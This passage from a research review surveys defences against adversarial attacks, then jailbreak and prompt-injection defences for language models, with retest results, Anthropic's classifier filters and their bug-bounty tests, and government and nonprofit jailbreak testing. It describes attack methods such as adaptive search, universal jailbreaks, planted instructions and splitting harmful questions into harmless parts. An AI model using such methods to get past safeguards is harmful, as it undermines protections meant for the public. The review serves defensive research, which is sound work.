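Choosing one defence per idea has a similar effect. Tramèr and colleagues did this to cover a range of strategies, and dropped no targets after seeing the results. But Carlini and colleagues note that there are dozens of variants of adversarial training, and a sample with one paper per idea leaves out almost all of them. Suppose a third of the 4,100 papers were variants of adversarial training or had mathematical proofs, and all of those held up, along with 5% of the rest. About 1,500 papers would have survived, mostly versions of a few ideas.

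The retesters also chose defences mainly from leading conferences, which reject most submissions. If those papers were better tested than the average preprint, defences in the literature as a whole would fail more often than the ones retested.

The ICLR 2018 sample is the least open to these objections because it includes every paper that fitted a fixed rule. But it has only nine defences, two of them successes, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%, or roughly 100 to 2,500 of the 4,100 papers. Athalye and colleagues also left out two defences with proofs. If those count as successes, the share rises from 22% to 36%.

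### What the failures were worth

Adversarial training has held up against a long series of attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for Madry's version on CIFAR-10 in 2018, and later attacks have lowered that by only about three points. Zhang and colleagues write that, among defences without proofs, those not based on adversarial training "all end up broken without exception". That is a strong claim, since most defences have never been retested, but none of the retests done by hand contradicts it.

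Evaluators also learned what to check from the broken defences. The 2018 failures led to BPDA and the warning signs, and the designers of all thirteen defences in the 2020 retest shared their code publicly or on request. The approach later proved useful outside image research, when researchers retested twelve defences for language models in 2025. Some failed ideas were also worth revisiting, since adversarial training built on earlier attempts that researchers had wrongly dismissed.

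Researchers learn less from each further failure of a familiar kind. Retesters had to invent techniques to break the 2018 defences. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues said in 2024 that their own attack needed nothing more. By then, a designer could have found the fault before publication by running attacks that were already public.

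## Published defences against jailbreaks of language models

By the time chatbots became popular at the end of 2022, researchers who worked on image classifiers had learned to distrust any defence that nobody had attacked with full knowledge of its design. Many of them moved on to language models, and papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection soon multiplied. Few designers of the new defences tested them that strictly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of these defences and bypassed all of them, with success rates above 90% for most.

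### How the work moved to language models

The first attacks on chatbots came from outside the research field. According to *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), the term "prompt injection" first appeared in a few blog posts in 2022, and "jailbreak" spread through social media, where Reddit users popularised a prompt called "Do Anything Now". Later in 2022, the researchers Perez and Ribeiro published a paper on making GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, drop its task or reveal its hidden instructions.

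Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, studied 932 arXiv papers from a database of language-model vulnerabilities that the software company Promptfoo maintains. Three of the papers date from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026. The team seems to have copied the database in early April, so the 305 papers probably cover little more than three months. The team used a language model to extract the attacks each paper discusses, which found jailbreaks in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192, with some papers discussing both.

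The database is far from complete, and Promptfoo does not publish its rules for including papers. Iyer and colleagues compared it with the references of an independent survey on AI agents and found that it contained only 8 of the 26 attack papers it should have included. If the database missed papers at that rate everywhere, the true number of papers would be about 3,000, though the sample is small and the number could be anywhere from 1,900 to 5,600. At six person-months per paper, the assumption used earlier for the arXiv lists, 3,000 papers represent about 1,500 person-years.

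Defences make up a minority of this work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking from 2022 to 2026, searched arXiv, Google Scholar, OpenReview and three publishers' libraries for phrases such as "jailbreak attack", "jailbreak defense" and "LLM agent", combined with words for agents' planning, memory and use of tools. By August 2026 the search had found 271 candidates on attacks and 88 on defences, which manual screening reduced to 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences. The 63 are a selection of the published defences, since the hand count described earlier found 22 papers mainly about defending language models in Waseda University's list for August 2026 alone.

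*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) gives yearly counts of both attacks and defences for a smaller subject, robots and other machines controlled by a language model or a similar model.

| Year | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8 |
| 2025 | 21 | 27 |
| 2026, to 15 August | 30 | 23 |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 48 attack papers and 37 defence papers. Such a roughly equal split is unusual. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang (2026) counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among those cited in 16 reviews of AI security. Another 15 surveys averaged 2.15 attack papers to each defence paper. These reviews also cover images, speech and privacy, so they describe the whole field. Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to different standards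 of proof. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one model once, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, against attackers who adapt, without making the model less useful. Companies also keep many of their defences private.

None of these surveys counts how many authors had previously worked on adversarial examples, but author lists show that prominent researchers continued into the new area. Five of the eight people who created RobustBench, the image leaderboard, were among the twelve people who created JailbreakBench, a 2024 test set for jailbreaks. Tom Goldstein, who led the University of Maryland's GARD project, co-wrote an early study of defences for chatbots in 2023. In the data of Iyer and colleagues, 376 of the 932 papers mention GCG, an automatic attack from 2023 whose inventors include Carlini and Zico Kolter, a co-author of the noise-based certificates for ImageNet.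 Of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, at least four have a co-author who had already published on attacking or protecting earlier kinds of model. The others include company products and a technique from a website that teaches prompting. Given how fast the total has grown, researchers from the image field probably wrote a minority of the papers, but they built many of the tools that others use.

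### The main kinds of defence

Refusal training is the most basic defence. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer, and add prompts that got past earlier versions. StruQ and MetaSecAlign apply the idea to prompt injection by planting false instructions in the training data, so that the model learns to follow only the user. This resembles adversarial training on images, where trainers can generate new attacks throughout training because each takes only about ten steps. GCG, an attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Designers have therefore usually trained against attacks prepared in advance, and a model can learn to resist those without learning to resist new ones.

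A filter is a second model that reads the user's request, the answer or the documents an agent retrieves. When it flags something as unsafe, the system blocks it and shows a standard refusal. Filters are popular because developers can add them without changing the main model. Three of the four filters in the retest (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small classifiers built on BERT, an older language model, and trained on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. A filter also blocks some harmless text, and making it stricter catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

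Some defences change a language model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which it turns text. Certain patterns in these numbers tend to accompany harmful content. Circuit Breakers retrains the model so that its internal state moves away from those patterns when it begins to form a harmful answer, while its state on harmless text stays nearly the same. This is meant to work however the user words the request. In a related method, trainers alter the internal numbers directly to find the worst case. Because these numbers vary continuously, as pixel values do, trainers can use the efficient search that works on images.

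Prompt-based defences change only the instructions around the request, which takes almost no extra computation. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text and tells the model to treat them differently. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted document to keep the model on that request. RPO searches automatically for wording that makes the model refuse a set of known attacks.

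A few defences against prompt injection rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and places the untrusted text beside it. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. MELON runs an agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the documents. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the instruction to take that action must have come from a document. Other defences randomly alter the user's input before the model reads it, much as some of the failed image defences did.

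### The retest of twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques. They adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed themselves plenty of computing power. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks in the strict sense, where the user is the attacker. The researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection.

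Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences. They say most had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, their attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, the two jailbreak defences. The reported success rate for attacks on MetaSecAlign was 2%, but they measured 96%. Their attacks on StruQ succeeded every time. Data Sentinel had been reported to miss almost no attacks, but the researchers bypassed it every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task about as well as an unprotected one.

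The retesters tested the remaining defences in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings, and some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. The table compares a fixed attack included in the benchmark with an automatic search that could try up to 800 versions per scenario. The attack rates come from about 80 scenarios. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, which shows how much the defence interferes with normal use.

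| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
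| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack is a poor test of defences. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so any defence added to that model would have scored perfectly. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which fits the results in the Gemini column. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting cut the attacker's success rate from 75% to 47%. That is a large difference for 80 scenarios, but it may be misleading because the search ran only once on each scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well.

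People did better than the automatic search. More than 500 took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and each challenge was beaten by at least one of them. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search tried, the participants together succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. Among the participants who tried them all, the best succeeded in 75%.

A defence that always fails in the end can still make successful attacks much rarer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of the contest's submissions succeeded without MELON and only 0.4% with it. That reduction would help a company that can limit attempts or close accounts. Among the other defences, Spotlighting cut the success rate against xAI's Grok 4 from 10.9% to 2.7%, but in most pairings of defence and model the rate stayed about the same or rose. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was higher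 with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), probably because participants differed in skill and in how often they resubmitted text that had already worked.

The twelve defences are not a random sample. Even if they were, zero survivors out of twelve would be compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 22%, or about 14 of the 63 defences in *SoK*. Nasr and colleagues also left out one promising kind of defence, represented by CaMeL, in which the system fixes the agent's plan before reading any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, a planted instruction could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. This approach works only for tasks that can be planned in advance, and it does little against jailbreaks, because there the harmful request comes from the user who sets the task.

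Earlier retests of 41 image defences found that 2 held up, both forms of adversarial training. Text has no proven equivalent so far. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade ago, because designers mostly reuse old lists of attacks or run a generic attack without adapting it to the defence.

### The case that progress has stalled

Better testing might fix this, but some researchers think the problem itself is harder to solve. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field struggled for a decade with a simple problem and has now taken on harder ones. They list seven difficulties in securing language models, six of which apply to jailbreaks. The other concerns the boundaries of training data, which matter more for privacy.

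On definitions, they first argue that there is no formal test for harmful text. Researchers also disagree about which attacks should count. If a user pastes in dangerous instructions and asks the model to repeat them, the model produces harmful text, but this reveals nothing about its weaknesses. Attackers in image research may change only the input, whereas researchers studying text often also let them retrain the model or remove parts of it, because an attacker who wants only the dangerous information doesn't care whether the model still works for anyone else.

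Jailbreaks are harder to defend against than attacks on image models because the two methods that worked on images don't carry over. Mathematical guarantees need a precise limit on what the attacker can do, and adversarial training needs a fast way to find strong attacks, but neither is available for jailbreaks. Designers therefore train against known attacks, add filters or scramble the input. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody can analyse or measure the security of any of these methods in a well-defined way.

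Their third complaint is about measurement, particularly the use of one language model to judge another. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack that works on the model may also work on the judge, which then labels a harmful answer harmless. If a designer builds a filter from the same judge that scores the test, the filter will block everything the judge would flag and get a perfect score by definition, while missing every harmful answer that the judge misses. Many of the most important models are also available only through their makers' services, and companies update them without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same system.

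The audit by Iyer and colleagues supports this complaint. They divided attacks into 24 combinations of goal and method. Three leading benchmarks, HarmBench, AgentDojo and a similar one for agents, cover at most 6 of the 24. Authors used 29 different names for GCG, which makes it hard to tell from titles whether two papers studied the same thing. About 74% of the categories in their catalogue concern getting past safety training, and no benchmark tests attacks that aim to overload a service or run up its costs. This is some evidence for the misdirection version of the neglect claim, since a large literature concentrates on one kind of failure.

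The ICML 2026 version of the paper has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, but its abstract is more cautious. In it, Rando and colleagues call progress on the older image problems "slow" and warn that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". The retest by Nasr and colleagues, which came months after the first version and shares two of its authors, fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because poor testing habits, which designers can change, could also explain most of the failures.

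### Simpler problems

Schwinn and colleagues agree with most of this diagnosis. By their count, adaptive attacks broke more than 50 image defences from leading conferences. They argue that, to avoid a repeat, researchers on language models should divide the problem into measurable parts rather than tackle all of it in every paper.

A team could test robustness on a single, easily recognised harm, for example by training a model never to use certain slurs and then checking whether attackers can make it do so. A simple program can search the output for those words, so the result doesn't depend on a judge. This would separate robustness from the much harder question of what a model ought to say, and would stop benchmarks from adding together unrelated harms. Some tests count copying protected text as a failure, although some developers never tried to train their models against it.

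Schwinn and colleagues also propose a test with a known solution. Developers would train a model to keep a secret, such as a key, unless the user enters a particular hidden phrase. An attack succeeds if it obtains the secret. Because the designers know that at least one input works, a failed attack shows that the search was too weak. Current tests of language models lack this kind of check. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always succeed, so if a defence survives such an attack, the test is faulty. With text, even unlimited attacks often fail unless people put in a lot of work, so a tester cannot tell whether an attack failed because the model is strong or because the attack is weak.

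They also ask academics to work mainly on open models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged, and to set up shared leaderboards like RobustBench. Companies could help by offering researchers fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period.

The main objection, which they discuss themselves, is that simple tests could draw researchers away from real threats. A company's chatbot has filters, monitoring and limits on use, and an attacker must get past all of them. Some of the most effective jailbreaks were simple rewordings that people found and automatic attacks had missed. CIFAR-10 is another reason for caution, because progress there reached a plateau even though a precise objective and a shared leaderboard made results comparable. Rando and colleagues still make a similar recommendation. They argue that papers aiming at scientific understanding should study narrow, formal problems,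 and that papers about real security should show a clear and immediate harm. If researchers can't solve the narrow problems, they have little hope of solving the broad ones.

In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues doubted that other researchers would break language-model defences in large numbers, as they had with image defences, because attacks were slow and expensive. Nasr and colleagues partly contradicted this prediction eight months later by breaking twelve such defences, but their team included staff from three of the richest AI companies and had a computing budget that few university groups could match.

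### Grounds for hope

The simplest reply to Rando and colleagues is that newer models are harder to attack, and the contest offers some support for this. In one challenge without an added defence, 14.3% of submissions succeeded against Grok 4 and 0.2% against GPT-5 Mini. A seventyfold difference on the same task must come largely from how developers trained the models. Rando and colleagues accept that models have become safer against the average attack, but they see little improvement against the best one. Both claims can be true. Someone beat every challenge in the contest, but most people may not bother to attack a model if it takes many attempts. The best attack matters more when the harm is rare but catastrophic.

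Carlini has argued that a text prompt gives an attacker fewer options than an image with a million pixel values, which is another reason for hope, but this advantage disappears as prompts get longer. Under the usual limit on alterations, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 values, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of one picture. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has only about 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. A prompt of about 760 tokens, roughly a page of text, has as many versions as the photograph, and most chatbots accept much longer prompts. Most of those strings are gibberish, but most altered pictures are also useless to an attacker.

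The difficulty of searching text automatically probably matters more. It helps explain why the automatic search failed in a quarter of the scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while undefended image networks nearly always fail completely. It also hampers defenders, who need strong attacks for training and testing. If someone invents a much better search, measured robustness could drop quickly, and defences that now look good would turn out to be untested against strong attacks.

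Defenders can also filter a chatbot's output, because the answer contains the harmful content itself and a second model can read it before the user does. An image classifier outputs only a label, which gives a filter almost nothing to examine. Schwinn and colleagues treat this difference as a new opportunity and cite strong results for input and output classifiers, including one that Anthropic built. The retest's results for filters are weak evidence against such systems, because three of the filters were small classifiers that looked for planted instructions in documents, where harmful and ordinary text can look alike.

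Rando and colleagues consider the related argument that jailbreaks should be easier to stop because some content is unacceptable in any context. They reply that users can split a harmful question into harmless parts, so a system that checks each answer separately may approve all of them. This is a serious problem for filters, though it requires more knowledge from the attacker, who must know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers.

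Prompt injection may be the more promising of the two problems because its goals are clearer. A program can check, for example, whether an agent sent an unauthorised email. Designers can also restrict an agent's actions, as CaMeL does, so that security depends less on whether the model recognises an attack. Some researchers are attempting guarantees as well. Three titles about language-model systems on Waseda University's list for August 2026 contain the word "certified" or "certifiable", including one about conversations with several turns. The titles don't show how strong the guarantees are, but such work would at least meet Rando and colleagues' demand for problems with verifiable solutions.

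## Safeguards built by AI companies and tested by governments

Most of the chatbot defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 were small add-ons, such as a modest filter or extra wording in the prompt. Some AI companies have built much more extensive protections around a few dangerous subjects, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. These protections are the best evidence so far that concentrated effort can improve robustness. The companies measured most of the results themselves, but government testers and a nonprofit have checked some of them.

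### How Anthropic built its filters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that make a model answer nearly every harmful question on a subject. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need correct, detailed answers at many steps and couldn't tell which ones were wrong, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use to them.

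The filters start from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules that sorts content into allowed and forbidden categories. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed categories, the filters would block too many harmless questions.

A language model with no safety training then writes questions and answers for every category. To produce more examples, Anthropic's team translates and paraphrases these and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another program generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and contractors supply harmless questions. When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and create new examples instead of collecting real ones.

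The team uses this material to train two language models as filters. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each token, how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Users see the text as it appears, so the second filter can't wait for the end, and it can't undo a decision to stop. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. With p_t for the filter's estimate after token t, the score they train on is:

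score_t = (1 − ω) · p_t + ω · max(p_1, …, p_t), with ω rising from 0 to 1

Suppose the estimates for a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Early in training the third score is 0.2, so the false alarm at 0.8 no longer affects it. Late in training the third score is 0.8, because in real use the second estimate would already have stopped the answer. Training on the late version alone tends to be unstable, so the team shifts to it gradually.

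### What outside attackers achieved

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, in which outsiders earn money for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for one approach that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer.

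The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When an answer had to match the unprotected model's level of detail, no report answered more than five, and the best attacker's reports together answered six.

Sharma and colleagues used that last figure to estimate how much the filters would hinder an attacker whose project takes ten steps. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting full details at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of getting them at all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, since a real attacker could try again or look up the missing steps elsewhere.

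The prototype succeeded partly because it refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault outside the filters had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter was triggered.

Most of the protection came from the filters, not the model's safety training. In a sample of the attackers' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the request filter added, and 0.5% with both filters.

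The team then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with many more rules about harmless content. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded against Claude without filters, and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, so the extra refusals mostly affected chemists and students.

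The 4.4% figure comes from attacks that Anthropic generated itself, some of them using techniques left out of the training data. Human attackers were more inventive. In February 2025 the company put a protected model online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

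Anthropic points out that the demo was easier to beat than a real product would be. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the recipe to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them and investigate suspicious accounts.

### A cheaper successor

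The first design checked the request with one filter and the answer with another, so it could miss a conversation that was dangerous only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. It detected more attacks but took 50% more compute to run.

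To reduce computation, the developers put a lightweight filter in front of the more demanding one. The lightweight filter checks all traffic and passes on whatever looks suspicious, which was about 10% of traffic in the first version. It can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it never refuses a conversation itself.

In the final version the cheap filter is a probe, a small formula that reuses numbers the chatbot computes anyway while it writes. With ψ for those numbers and learned weights W and b:

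P(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b), where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1

On a mid-sized open model, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter. When the probe flags something suspicious, the system averages its score with the separate filter's at nearly equal weights. The two together are better than either alone because they make different mistakes.

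The table compares the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested with paid attackers. An attack counts as a serious flaw if, on more than five of eight questions, it got at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Attack attempts | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Cost, first row = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
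| Separate request and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the last version in about 1,736 hours.

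The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for greater robustness. If the last version had been no stronger than the first, we would expect attackers to find about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none by luck about 12% of the time. The questions and the rewards also changed between rounds. Cost fell almost thirtyfold. If the first row cost about as much as the 2025 filters, the successor adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model instead of 24%. Its refusal rate of one query in 2,000 comes from a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026.

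Attacks that get through also tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Guessing would score 25%. An attacker may therefore get much worse help with chemistry than the model could normally give, though the difference between the two scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces capability less.

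### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also uses several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse, filters conversations, and looks for abusive accounts afterwards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's biology safeguards use a similar two-stage design, with a fast filter that detects the topic and a second filter that takes more compute and judges the content. Google has published work on probes for Gemini that use the same principle.

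In 2026 OpenAI put more of its effort into the model itself. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the filters that protect the public product, so they understate the whole system's strength.

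The tests also favor the new model in other ways. OpenAI created the system card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts by telling attacker models to beat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to score badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which makes the test fairer. But tests that use a fixed set of attacks have misled designers for years.

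A second test in the system card lets the attackers adapt over several turns, and Astra succeeds only if it withstands all n attempts. This standard is demanding because a model with a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt would withstand a hundred in a row only 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

OpenAI reports that training against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, raised the share of prompt injection attacks resisted from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate about eighteenfold. This approach is close to adversarial training on images, the one method that held up for image classifiers. If outsiders confirm the result with their own attacks, it would be the nearest equivalent for language models.

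### How long the UK institute's experts needed

The most useful outside measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, often at the companies' invitation. It measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. On biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, using a flaw that was already public. The later model took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

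The Institute doesn't name the two models. It also reports that its experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, and that the answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The fortyfold difference is large, but it comes from one pair of models, and the time to the first success depends partly on luck and on what the experts already knew.

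Safeguards are much weaker elsewhere. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the Institute's staff, reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Their users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any filter, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. Models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

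The Institute attributes these differences mostly to the effort and money that companies put into safeguards. It found almost no connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, so gains in capability alone are unlikely to make models robust soon. In data from a public contest, scores on GPQA explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models.

This is the most direct support for the view that more work would have produced more robustness. However, it rests on the judgement of testers who know the companies well, because the Institute publishes no spending figures to compare with the hours. Some of biology's advantage may also arise because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a company can block such questions without losing many customers. Computer security is harder because defenders and attackers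 often ask for the same thing.

Experts have continued to get past even the strongest safeguards, including the two-stage version of Anthropic's filters. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that gets past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. The institute has not announced a newer comparison of the hours needed to get past different models' safeguards in any of the safeguard research it has listed since then, up to November 2026.

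### What the effort cost

Anthropic's papers allow a rough estimate of the effort behind its filters.

Anthropic paid outside attackers $95,000 in the first bounty and $55,000 after the public demo, or about $20 and $15 per hour of attack. Security experts normally charge far more. The bounties paid mainly for success, so most participants earned little, and a well-paid team might have tried harder.

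Attackers spent about 10,200 hours on the prototype, the public demo and the final successor combined. Cunningham and colleagues report the number of attempts on the other three versions but not the total hours. If attackers worked on those at the same pace as on the final version, about 114 attempts an hour, they spent another 13,100 hours. The total would then be roughly 23,000 hours, or about 12 person-years.

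The first paper has more than 40 authors and the second has 29, with nearly 60 people named on at least one of them. Anthropic identifies 11 core contributors to the first paper and eight to the second. If core contributors spent six to twelve months on each project and the others spent one to three months, the two projects took between 14 and 32 person-years of staff time. Including the attackers' time brings the total to about 25 to 45 person-years.

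On the assumptions used earlier, thousands of academic defence papers took about 2,050 person-years, so Anthropic's filters took 1% to 2% as much labour. The comparison leaves out staff who maintain the filters, follow up on alarms or watch criminal forums, as well as computing, which may have cost more than all the staff. If a company spends $100 million a year running its models, filters that add 23.7% cost $23.7 million a year, and filters that add 1% cost $1 million. Making filters cheaper probably matters as much as making them better, because companies can afford to use cheaper filters on more traffic.

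A person-year at Anthropic did not necessarily achieve as much as fifty at a university, because the academic defences faced a harder problem. They had to withstand attackers who knew the model's weights, while Anthropic's attackers could only send requests, and the company has to block harmful answers on only a few subjects. Its filters also draw on published work, including earlier research on probes and the jailbreaks that academics had described. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in turn, appeared at ICLR, an academic conference, in 2026.

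### The state of deployed safeguards in late 2026

By autumn 2026 both companies treated filters on dangerous subjects as a normal part of a release. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5, released in July, could help people make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, and gave it the same protection as the model before it. It then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 that protection too. Some customers can use models without these filters after a manual check of their identity and data security.

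Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for a model it released in June, describes filters that detect requests about hacking and pass them to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. All of these arrangements hinder legitimate work, and OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some of it, including tasks that have little to do with security.

Independent tests in 2026 gave conflicting results on how strong the best safeguards are. The most favourable result comes from the nonprofit FAR.AI's test of four leading models, described in its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. They tried every attack on each model with harmful requests about weapons and cybersecurity. An attack counted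 as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | over $14,200 |

These four models faced identical attacks, so the large differences between them must come from their safeguards. This supports the UK institute's view that the strength of safeguards depends on how much effort companies put into them. FAR.AI, which had previously tested versions of Anthropic's filters for the company, describes its leaderboard as a minimum standard. A model that passes has withstood known techniques, but this is little evidence that it would withstand new ones.

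GPT-5.6 withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but skilled testers looking for new ones repeatedly got past its safeguards. According to a summary of the model's system card by the security company Penligent, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. Its experts had extensive inside access, which an ordinary attacker would lack. They also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch, a service that follows technology policy.

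Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), he recommends that companies constantly attack their own systems, update them quickly, and prepare for safeguards to fail, so that an attack costs more than attackers can spend. The proof does not show how long it would take to find such a prompt, and companies have managed to increase that time. At $200 an hour, the UK institute's 7 hours of expert work would cost $1,400, and the 100 hours that one of Anthropic's attackers needed would cost $20,000. These sums would deter a curious teenager but would hardly deter a government or a well-funded terrorist group.

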